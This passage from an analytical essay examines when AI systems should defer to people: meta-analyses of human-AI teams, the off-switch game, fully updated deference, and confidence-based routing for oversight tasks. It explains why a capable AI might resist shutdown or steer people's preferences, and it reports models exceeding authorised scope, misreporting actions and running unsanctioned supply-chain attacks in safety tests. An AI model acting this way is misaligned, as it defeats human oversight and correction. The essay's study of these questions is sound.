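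These averages combine experiments with very different results, and they weight all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth including people if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

The results also seem to improve over time. Compared with whichever did better alone, people or AI, the effect of combining them was −0.56 for papers from 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. This might mean that researchers were learning how to combine people and AI. But the teams' performance relative to people alone barely changed between 2020 and 2022, while their performance relative to AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. The later experiments could also have produced this pattern by using AI that was weaker relative to the participants.

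### Later studies of generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers newer systems with a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically by searching for papers, deciding which qualify and extracting the numbers. Its October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set.

People with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments but remains statistically significant. Its confidence interval overlaps with the one from the first meta-analysis, and the studies cover different tasks, so the results don't show that the loss has grown.

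Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements include a comparison with AI alone, so most of the recent experiments show whether AI helps people but not whether people still help AI. The automation is also a source of error, since the three researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. They warn that a second AI used for further checks may make mistakes similar to those of the first.

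### Formulas and the broken leg

Psychologists faced a version of this problem before machine learning. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas on questions such as whether a patient would respond to treatment or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas usually did at least as well. In 1996, Meehl and William Grove reviewed 136 such studies and found that clinicians were clearly better in only eight, which they attributed to chance and to the clinicians having had more information than the formula.

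Meehl also described a case in which a person should override the formula. The formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to take into account.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who could override a formula freely found too many "broken leg" exceptions, so their changes reduced accuracy overall. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding less often, but said that nobody had studied this adequately.

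The broken-leg example gives little support to confidence-based routing. The formula has no data on the leg, so its confidence that the man will go to the cinema stays high, the router never flags the case, and a person has to step in unprompted. A language model that could read about the injury in the man's notes would not need correction. The remaining cases involve facts that never reach the model, which are central to the third view.

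### Chess teams

In chess, people continued to help after machines had overtaken them. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which teams of people and chess programs, known as centaurs, did better than the best people and the best programs alone. Players reported that they could tell where they were better than their program and where it was better than them, even though it was stronger overall. Their interventions therefore seem to have improved play. But chess programs have become much stronger since 2008, so these tournaments don't show that a person would still improve a program's play today.

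The paper's experiments replaced the human player with Maia, a neural network that imitates human moves, and paired it with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. They found considerable potential for such a team to outperform its members. A network trained by reinforcement learning, without any chess expertise, was also better than an expert at recognising which partner had the advantage. So even when human moves are valuable, a machine may be better at deciding when to play them. However, Maia is only a rough guide to what a real human player would contribute in a timed game.

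### Doctors with and without AI

In medicine, whether AI has overtaken people depends on which doctors and models are compared. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2 made the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time. Expert physicians were 15.8% more accurate, while non-experts were about as accurate as the models. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* summarises work by Brodeur and colleagues, who found that a later reasoning model outperformed physicians on several tests of diagnosis and treatment, including some with real emergency cases.

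*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that compared physicians using a language model, physicians without one, and the model alone. Researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases using their usual resources, with or without the model. Each had an hour for up to six cases, and graders scored their reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

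Access to the model therefore gave physicians very little of its advantage. The reason isn't clear from the scores. Physicians may have overruled good answers, or they may not have asked the questions that would have produced them. Written cases also favour the model because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include.

Campagner and colleagues' clinical data give more direct evidence: where the AI, which was simulated, was more accurate on average, doctors' overrides removed accuracy.

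Some trials have found larger benefits for doctors. McDuff and colleagues, for example, reported that physicians using a language model made more accurate diagnoses than physicians working with or without ordinary search. But this compares doctors with other doctors. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recommends testing AI alone, people alone and people with AI. Only a study with all three can show whether the doctor improves on the AI.

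### Overriding is different from routing

Supporters of deferral can reply that most of these studies let people override the AI freely, whereas with routing the system decides which cases people answer. A person may be poor at choosing when to override and still be more accurate than the model on the cases the system sends them.

The first meta-analysis contains very little evidence on this, because only four of its 370 measurements come from systems that divided the work in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be negative.

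One of these experiments, by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), tested routing directly. Their model classified images and also estimated how likely a person was to classify each one correctly. It kept an image when its own confidence was higher than this estimate and otherwise passed the image to a person. People alone were right 67% of the time and the AI 75%, but the combination reached 84%, so people must have corrected at least a third of the AI's errors. This clearly shows that people can improve on a more accurate AI. It also shows the value of predicting the person's accuracy as well as the model's, though people had many errors to correct because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the images.

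Another experiment divided each assessment between physical therapists and an AI. The therapists reviewed an analysis of a patient and gave feedback on particular features, and the AI then produced the assessment. Alone, the therapists were right 75% of the time and the AI 87%. Together they were right 93% of the time. The therapists improved the AI's answer by giving it information, without replacing it with their own. In the third experiment, people edited summaries written by an AI. The edited summaries were better than the AI's but worse than the ones people wrote themselves.

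The newer meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work (*p* = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory because they tested many characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons, and because those characteristics overlap between studies. Dividing the work can also mean giving people and AI different parts of a task, rather than routing whole cases to one or the other.

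*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reports a test that used 159 radiologists' assessments of 324 chest X-rays. For each case, a trained policy chose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who had seen the AI's assessment. Each option produced a probability that an abnormality was present. The score was 1 minus the distance between that probability and the true answer (0 or 1), minus a penalty whenever a radiologist took part.

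When radiologists' time was free, choosing case by case raised the average score by 0.025 over using the best single option for every case. Some advantage remained at low and moderate charges for their time, but at higher charges the policy returned to using the AI alone. Radiologists could therefore add a little when the system chose which cases to use them on.

Routing has been less successful on tasks closer to AI oversight. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they used the policy that did best on the test items for each combination, routing averaged 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

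The reply therefore weakens the evidence for step 3 more than it weakens the argument itself. Results from free overriding can't show that routing fails, but routing still helps only if people are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. A designer has to check this for the task at hand by comparing unaided human answers to the flagged cases with the model's, because it can't be inferred from the model's overall lead or the team's overall score.

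## The view that people must still be asked about aims, permission and facts only they hold

The first two views compare people and models as rival sources of answers to the same question, but some questions have to be put to a particular person. Suppose an AI assistant is booking a hotel for Alice. It may know far more about hotels than she does, but it may still need to ask whether she minds street noise, whether it may spend £400 of her money, and whether her meeting is still on Thursday. Her first answer expresses a preference, the second gives or refuses permission, and the third supplies a fact the assistant doesn't have.

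Some of these reasons for asking weaken more than others as systems improve. An assistant can learn to predict Alice's preferences and may gain access to her calendar. But even if it correctly predicts that she would approve the payment, she has not yet approved it.

### Who is right about preferences

Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on a set of cases determined by human preferences. They accept that AI may become good at predicting what people would want in unfamiliar situations. But because human values keep changing, they think AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. If they are right, human accuracy on these cases stays at 100% however good the model becomes, so deferring can't lower accuracy.

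The claim is more plausible for what people want than for what they say they want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) notes that people want different things at different times, want something but not its consequences, and sometimes don't know what they want. People can also be clear about their aims and still misjudge which plan would achieve them. For example, Alice knows best whether she likes quiet rooms, but she may be wrong about whether a particular room will be quiet.

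### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard formal argument for asking about preferences. A robot, which can stand for any autonomous system, is considering an action worth *U* to a person, where *U* may be positive or negative. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know *U*. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person can let it continue or switch it off.

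| Robot's choice | Value if the person would switch it off | Value if the person would let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the person allows the action exactly when *U* is zero or more. Waiting then keeps every good outcome and removes every bad one, so it can never be worse on average than the other choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. The advantage is:

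**gain from asking = min(expected benefit from good outcomes, expected loss from bad outcomes)**

Each term is an average over all cases, with outcomes of the other kind counted as zero. The formula has the same form as the ceiling on routing in the first section, because a person who never misjudges *U* is an oracle router between acting and doing nothing.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through a version of computer scientist Stuart Russell's hotel example. By the assistant's estimate, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The gain of 8 is the expected loss that her refusals prevent (a 40% chance of refusal × an average loss of 20).

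If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the assistant is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Asking still helps, but only by half a point (40.5 against 40 for booking outright). That gain would disappear if the question took even a little of Alice's time or annoyed her slightly.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that a system should not always defer. For example, they think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. The car can be fairly sure what it ought to do, and the toddler couldn't tell whether something was wrong with its driving.

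In the hotel example, even rare mistakes can remove the gain from asking. Neth considers an assistant that hears Alice over a noisy channel and is equally likely to mishear a yes or a no. When the booking could be worth −40 to 60, asking is better until the error rate reaches about 31%. When the range is −10 to 90, booking without asking becomes better at an error rate of just over 1%. The same calculation applies if Alice gives the wrong answer at random. So a system that is already confident about what somebody wants has a reason to ask only if the answers are extremely reliable.

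Purely random errors are a harsh assumption, since people are less likely to slip when much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore let the chance of approval rise smoothly with *U*, so that errors are common when *U* is near zero and rare when it is far from zero. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then:

**gain from asking = σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c***

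Here *s* is how steeply the chance of approval rises with *U*, averaged over the robot's belief, and *c* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow *U*. The second is the expected loss from overruling if it happened at random. If the person's decisions don't depend on *U*, *s* is zero and asking can't help.

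A designer could make a robot more willing to defer by making it extremely uncertain, but the robot would become less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy signal of a customer's preferences, and found that it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the strength of that evidence. The loss from extra uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. In effect, the robot needs to be calibrated about preferences as well as facts.

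The person's competence therefore matters again in this game, because they must be able to tell whether the proposed plan serves their interests, though they don't need to think of a better one. That is easy for a hotel but may be very hard for a long technical plan. Asking people about their aims should stay useful longer than asking them to approve plans, because they can answer without predicting what a plan will do.

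### Obedience and its price

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's preferences over time. At each step the person, who knows their own preferences, orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The person tends to order good actions but makes mistakes. One kind of robot always obeys. Another infers the preferences that would explain all the orders so far, then takes the action that best serves those preferences.

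If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best version of the second robot does at least as well as the obedient one at every step. The two behave identically only if the person never gives a mistaken order. As the second robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one available. It can eventually gain more when the person makes more mistakes, but those mistakes also make it slower to learn.

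This result assumes that the robot's model is correct, but Milli and colleagues also tested incorrect models. In their simulations, the person chose among ten actions according to ten features. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it should but still did better than blind obedience. A robot whose model lacked some of the features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than blind obedience, because it treated sensible orders as mistakes when its model lacked the features that explained them.

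Milli and colleagues also offer a way to detect when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether the estimate would have led it to the same action. If the model is complete, the actions should nearly always match, because some set of preferences will usually make the order sensible. Frequent mismatches suggest that something is missing, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this recovered some of the value lost through missing features and did not reduce the value achieved in the long run when the model was complete. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience in the meantime.

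### The problem of fully updated deference

In both models, the robot defers because people know things about their preferences that it does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that a sufficiently capable system could extract this information and would then have no reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument.

Suppose a system has two remaining theories of what people want and considers them equally likely. Achieving the right goal would be worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, so if the system splits its effort between them, it can expect 50. People are less capable, but they know which goal is theirs and might achieve 60 if the system lets them switch it off. On these invented figures, the system should accept being switched off.

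That comparison leaves out another option: the system could avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which goal is theirs, and then pursue that goal itself, for a value close to 100. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now, while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. They note that with other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

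Making people's preferences impossible to learn doesn't keep the system deferring. The system defers because it treats people's behaviour as evidence of their real goal, and if it is, the system can learn the goal by watching them. If their behaviour revealed nothing, the system would have no reason to leave the decision to them. It would average over the uncertainty it couldn't resolve and act on the result.

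This matters only if the system ends up with the wrong goal, which could happen if the method by which it learns from people contains a mistake. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about human preferences but needs to learn only the colour, so it has no further use for people once they have told it.

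### Replies to the objection

Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, answered the objection in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He replied, among other things, that continuing to observe people is itself an action, which the system can propose like any other. He sees no problem with observation that is certain to be harmless. If it might do harm, for example by using scarce resources, the system is again unsure whether people would allow it and should ask.

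This works only while the system treats people's decisions as good evidence about its goal. The paperclip system would treat an attempt to switch it off as a mistake, since people would be stopping it for reasons unrelated to colour. It would treat everyone as being in the toddler's position, so the guarantee that asking never does worse would no longer apply.

Russell also argues that a system should never become certain of a badly wrong goal unless its designers had ruled out the right one from the start. Even then, a system whose goal was very slightly wrong could still give people 99.9% of what they wanted, probably far more than they would achieve alone. Yudkowsky replies that the system will stop learning once more evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it isn't certain. He expects its best estimate would still be far from human values under any learning rule that anyone can currently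 state.

Astral Codex Ten treats the main question as whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct, and leaves it open. The robot with missing features in Milli and colleagues' simulations is a small example of such a model, and it shows that the problem doesn't require anything as strange as paperclips. However, their test suggests that a system can sometimes notice that its model is incomplete.

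A different reply draws on Jain and colleagues' point about changing values. If people's preferences keep changing, no system is ever fully updated. But this supports asking only about changes the system can't predict, and better systems should predict more of them. People would still have a role in answering new questions, though probably a smaller one over time, and this does little to remove a capable system's reason to avoid being switched off.

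Neth adds that a system may choose not to seek the information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but his proof assumes a system that maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A system that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may choose not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. A system that isn't sure it will update correctly may also choose not to ask, and no system can update exactly in every case because the computation is too demanding.

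These models also differ from existing AI. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture behind current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to make a system trained by deep learning uncertain about its goal in the required sense. Russell accepts that this may be true of deep learning alone, but thinks future systems may combine it with more programmable methods. The off-switch game therefore gives a reason to build systems that ask about preferences, but no evidence that present systems would ask because they were uncertain.

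### Steering the answer

Asking people is less useful if the system can influence their answers. Good's theorem assumes that learning changes only the learner's beliefs, but Neth points out that the assistant's proposal might change what Alice wants. He warns that a system could have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy, and that letting people switch it off wouldn't solve this. Russell has raised a similar concern about social media algorithms that maximise engagement.

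The hotel example shows where the incentive comes from. When the booking could be worth −40 to 60, asking Alice honestly is worth 18 on average. Now suppose a sales pitch would make her value the hotel 40 points more. She would then always approve, and the booking would be worth 50 on average by her new preferences. By her old ones it would be worth only 10, because she would no longer refuse bookings that were bad for her. The system therefore has an incentive to make the pitch only if its designer counts her new preferences.

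Counting Alice's old preferences removes this incentive but creates other problems. People often change their minds for good reasons, such as learning something true about the hotel. And if the assistant hears from Alice only after the pitch, neither it nor its designer can easily tell what she wanted before.

Shutdown raises the same problem. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* considers a system that follows one goal until somebody presses a button and another goal afterwards. Its designers need to avoid accidentally giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press.

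Steering people's preferences is harder to detect than steering their factual judgments. When Jain and colleagues' raters abandoned right answers after reading the AI's reasoning, the error could be found by checking their answers against the labels. There is no such label for what someone would have wanted without the system's influence. This lack of an external check makes people the authority on their preferences, but it also makes manipulation of those preferences hard to measure.

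### Permission

In the off-switch game, asking is valuable only for the information it brings. If the assistant is certain that Alice would say yes, asking and booking are equally good, and booking is better if asking takes any time or effort. The game leaves out an ordinary reason for asking, which is that the decision belongs to someone else. Someone who correctly guesses that a neighbour would lend them a car still has no right to take it without asking. In some settings, the law also gives a person the right to decide.

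A designer can represent the need for permission by adding a penalty for acting without it, whatever the outcome. In the version where the assistant is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, asking is worth 38.5 if it mishears her 5% of the time, and booking without asking is worth 40, so the assistant books. A penalty of 5 lowers the value of booking without asking to 35, so the assistant asks. Unlike the value of information, this penalty doesn't shrink as the assistant learns more about Alice.

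Recent events suggest that capable systems don't reliably ask for permission. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe and didn't always report its actions accurately. Both articles draw on a Wall Street Journal report, and neither states how often the model overstepped or how confident it was when it did.

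Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect, being less prone to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. Training a model to push through obstacles may also teach it to continue when it lacks permission.

Low confidence probably would not identify such cases, because a model's confidence usually concerns whether its answer is right or its action will work. An agent might be 99% sure that a password will open a server without knowing whether anyone has allowed it to log in. Confidence-based routing would let the agent proceed, and a more capable agent would probably be even more confident.

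A designer could instead have the model estimate the probability that an action is authorised. This would catch cases where the model is unsure of its limits, but not cases where it is confident of having permission and wrong, or where it judges an action unauthorised and takes it anyway. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* provides some evidence of the last case. It describes tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then went ahead, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

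Across these tests, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of the simulation might have affected its behaviour, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary use. The recorded reasoning still shows that the model had already identified the limit in those runs, so a question triggered by uncertainty would have come too late or not at all. A requirement to ask would need to depend on the kind of action, such as spending money or contacting an outside system, and something other than the model's own judgement would need to enforce it.

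### Facts that never reach the system

People may also know something about the case that the system doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that even a robot that knew a person's preferences exactly could choose a disastrous action if it lacked a key fact that the person had. Private facts therefore remain a reason to ask people, despite the problem of fully updated deference.

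Pugnana and colleagues give the example of a score that doctors use to estimate the risk from acute bleeding in the gut. The score is based on nine variables, which don't include whether the patient takes anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting. A doctor may learn this by talking to the patient and consider it when deciding whether to admit them. An algorithm given only the nine variables can't use this information, however well its designers train it.

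Deferral uses the doctor's private knowledge badly because it replaces the model's verdict with the doctor's. The doctor's verdict depends on the private fact, but also on the doctor's assessment of the nine variables, which may be worse than the model's. Accepting the verdict brings in any mistakes in that assessment, while rejecting it discards the fact. If the doctor gives the system the fact instead, the system can combine it with the model's assessment of everything else.

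Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of serious bleeding at 10%, and the hospital admits anyone above 20%. Suppose also that only the doctor knows the patient takes an anticoagulant, and that taking one is three times as common among patients who go on to bleed seriously as among otherwise similar patients who don't. By Bayes' rule, this fact raises the odds of serious bleeding from 1:9 to 3:9, a risk of 25%, so the hospital should admit the patient, even though the doctor never estimated the risk.

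Even perfect routing can't always make up the difference. In the four-label task from the first section, model and expert are both wrong a quarter of the time if they guess independently, so a perfect router would reach only 75% accuracy.

The difference between a person's verdict and the facts behind it matters more as models improve. Once a model's verdict is more accurate than the person's, the person's verdict loses its value, but the facts may still be useful. For example, the physical therapists in the previous section gave feedback to an AI that was more accurate than they were, and its assessments improved as a result.

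Pugnana and colleagues propose training two models, one that uses only the usual data and one that also uses what an expert provides. The expert can give a verdict, but also a test result, a written report or a statement of how sure they are. Before asking, the system estimates how much this information would reduce its expected error, based on past cases in which experts supplied the same kind. It can therefore learn that asking about anticoagulants is worthwhile for certain patients, whether or not the first model is confident in its prediction.

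The system can't learn this for facts that almost never come up, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, so people also need a way to volunteer information it hasn't asked for.

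## Whether a model's confidence finds the cases people would get right

A model's low confidence may predict its own errors without predicting which questions people would answer correctly. A model may be unsure about a question that people find even harder, or confident in an answer that many people could see was wrong.

Figures from Xu and colleagues show how much this matters. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of their 952 test items, which included 122 of its low-confidence items. If a router had flagged those 122 and kept the rest, the published accuracies imply this split:

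| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI confident, so its answer stands | 610 | 220 |
| AI unsure, so a person answers | 46 | 76 |

Deferral can correct errors only among the 76 items in the bottom right, and it can only do damage among the 46 beside them. Nobody would review the 220 errors in the top right, which are three quarters of the total. ("Confident" is a generous word for some of these, because a few datasets were so hard that the AI was often wrong even on the items it was surest about.)

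The table doesn't show what people would have answered. Xu and colleagues report that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. If that share also holds for the test items, the cases where only one side was right divide roughly as follows:

| | Kept items (830) | Flagged items (122) |
|---|---|---|
| Only people right | about 66 | 19 |
| Only the AI right | about 244 | 22 |

People did relatively better on the items where the AI had low confidence. When only one of them was right, it was the AI about four times out of five on the items it kept, but just over half the time on the items it flagged. Deferring all the flagged items to people would still have lowered accuracy, because it would have corrected 19 answers but made 22 right answers wrong. More than three quarters of the errors that people could have corrected were among the items the AI kept.

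### Four more right answers in 952

The full collection had 1,886 items from nine sources, including web-search questions, long reading passages, graduate science and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer each item 20 times. They took its most common answer as final and averaged the confidence it stated when giving that answer. They also recruited 420 people without specialist training, who could look things up online, and took the majority answer from three of them on each item.

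They set one source aside, used 40% of the remaining items to convert confidence into probabilities and choose thresholds, and tested on the rest. One routing rule deferred to the person whenever the AI's confidence was low. A second also required the person to be confident, and a third required the AI's confidence to be both low and below the person's. The best result was 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points. Under every rule, the AI answered at least 93% of the items.

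The 0.4-point gain amounts to four items, three of them web-search questions and one a graduate science question. In the other six datasets, the best rules did not change accuracy.

Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small. A standard significance test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the study could barely distinguish this gain from no gain. They had aimed for at least 1,500 items, based on the effect that Jain and colleagues found in fact-checking, but their test used only 952, and the gain they observed was a quarter the size of that effect. The result is therefore weak evidence either way about whether routing helps.

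The earlier figure of 28.4% for people on the 122 low-confidence items is the accuracy of individuals. Majority votes were right 35.2% of the time, 2.5 points lower than the AI's accuracy, so sending every low-confidence item to a majority vote would have lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

Routing within this low-confidence set seemed to help when Xu and colleagues analysed individual responses. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between items and between participants, routing significantly improved on both the AI and people alone. The estimated odds of a right answer with routing were 2.6 times those of the AI. However, the threshold rules raised the raw accuracy of individual responses only from 37.7% to 39.3% at best. An odds ratio estimated within items can be large even when average accuracy changes little, and the change in average accuracy is what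 an oversight scheme would gain. The same analysis of majority votes found no significant effect. The sample was also still only 122 items, even with three responses to each.

### Confidence at chance on deception

Confidence was least useful on the tasks closest to oversight. Xu and colleagues tested 39 confidence scores, some of them recalibrated versions of others, on 306 transcripts where the task was to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. All had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, and recalibration can't fix a score that doesn't discriminate. The best score reached an AUROC of 0.81 on a mixture of low-confidence items from all eight datasets.

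The AUROC of 0.81 across the mixed datasets may overstate how well the confidence score works. Some of the datasets were much harder than others, so a score could do well just by being lower on the hard ones. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem in part of their later study by calculating AUROC within each dataset and averaging the results. If a router handles only one kind of task, the score has to work within that task.

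Some of the collapse on deception may come from the labels. Xu and colleagues attribute it mainly to SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent does a legitimate task and may secretly attempt a harmful one. They labelled a transcript deceptive only if the harmful task succeeded, so an agent that tried to leak data and failed would count as innocent, and a model that confidently called it suspicious would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who also used SHADE-Arena, found a case where the model's answer didn't match the label even though the transcript contained the leak the model had described. Nobody has counted such cases, so for now the chance-level result shows that confidence didn't predict agreement with these labels, which may not be quite the same as being right about deception.

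### Trying better signals

The gains may be small because stated confidence is a poor signal. Shi and colleagues tried many alternatives to it on their safety tasks, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people. The questions included whether a household robot should refuse a plan, whether an assistant's message was deceptive and which of two replies a user had preferred. Their main model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, was slightly more accurate overall than the committees of three people.

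Some signals used only the model's output: its stated confidence, how often five sampled answers agreed, and how widely the answers were spread. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Agreement among the three people had an AUROC of 0.64 for whether the committee was right. A router that compares the two sides therefore has a mediocre estimate for the model and a worse one for the committee.

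Routing lost an average of 0.3 points across the 260 combinations, but that average weights small datasets about as heavily as large ones and includes poor signals along with good ones. Over all 3,163 test items, a simple rule raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%, and the confidence interval for the gain excluded zero. The rule used the human answer if the people agreed with one another more than the model's five samples did, and otherwise kept the model's answer. Routing can therefore help on average, but this rule captured less than a tenth of the 12 points available to an oracle.

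The gain came mostly from factual questions, where the router beat Sonnet by 4.6 points on web-search items and 1.5 points on cultural knowledge. On the household robot's plans, the router was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% for Sonnet and 84.7% for people, so asking people every time would have worked better. Sonnet's five answers often all agreed that an unsafe plan was acceptable, and the router used Sonnet's judgment when agreement was tied. This blocked 39 corrections that people would have made.

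Shi and colleagues also checked directly whether uncertainty marks a human advantage. They took the items on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed and counted the cases where only one side was right:

| Items on which Sonnet was unsure | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge | 33 | 17 |
| Reasoning puzzles and similar tasks | 11 | 17 |

The same signal is a reason to defer on one task and a reason not to on the other, so a single confidence threshold for both would be wrong for at least one of them.

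A threshold on the model's confidence also ignores the information in people's answers. On 77 questions, all three people gave the same answer, while four of Sonnet's five answers agreed on a different one. A threshold rule kept Sonnet's answer on these questions, while the comparison rule used the people's. Keeping Sonnet's answer avoided 14 human errors but missed 21 cases where people would have corrected Sonnet. However, the comparison rule requires people to answer every question first, so it doesn't save human time, which is the usual reason for deferral.

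### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity might carry information that its stated confidence leaves out. Testing this requires access that companies rarely give for their most capable models, so Shi and colleagues used Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model with public weights. They trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. They also added a small set of trainable weights to the model and trained it to judge its own finished answers. Finally, they sampled many slightly different versions of such weights and measured how much the predictions varied.

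None of these methods consistently improved on the better single source. The trained judge had an average AUROC of 0.728, against 0.698 for agreement among five samples, a difference small enough to be chance. Shi and colleagues calculated that a score based on whether the model had been right in its four other attempts at the same question would reach 0.860. So there is considerable room for better signals, although nobody could use this one in practice because it requires the answer key.

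The trained judge did beat agreement on safety tasks, by 0.114. On SHADE-Arena, the model gave the same answer all five times on 62% of items, so agreement couldn't distinguish among them. The trained judge scored 0.665 there and agreement scored 0.560, both far below the answer-key calculation's 0.900.

All of these signals estimate only whether the model is right. The decision rule also depends on the person's chance of being right. Shi and colleagues tested one score that estimates this chance, and it had an AUROC of 0.606. Hemmer and colleagues' successful image router also predicted when people would be right, but people's mistakes on distorted photographs may be much easier to predict than their mistakes about deception or safety.

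Shi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict directly whether choosing the person over the model would improve the answer. The probe used the model's internal state after the question but before the answer, and it sent 95.8% of questions to people. This gave 13 more right answers than always using people, out of roughly 3,150. Qwen was less accurate than the raters overall, so people were the natural default. The result doesn't show how such a probe would perform with a model that is usually better than people, where it would have to pick out a small minority of cases for human review.

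### Routing by subject

Questions could also be routed to people or the AI by what they are about. Xu and colleagues read through the disagreements between the two and found apparent patterns. In one set of transcripts, people noticed assistants that manipulated users into giving away personal information, while the AI noticed suspicious links and code. On web-search questions, the 12 items that only people got right each needed a single lookup, whereas the AI was better at chaining several facts.

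Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written instructions for a language model, which read each new question and chose whether a person or the AI should answer it. This router was 1.1 points less accurate than the AI alone, or 1.2 points when the instructions included worked examples. Neither difference was statistically significant. The router did significantly better than the AI on one deception dataset and significantly worse on cultural knowledge.

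This is some evidence that the patterns were specific to the original questions or too vague to apply. On some logic puzzles, the router's choice depended on whether the instructions included examples. It described the same puzzle once as careful execution, which favours people, and once as formal reasoning, which favours AI.

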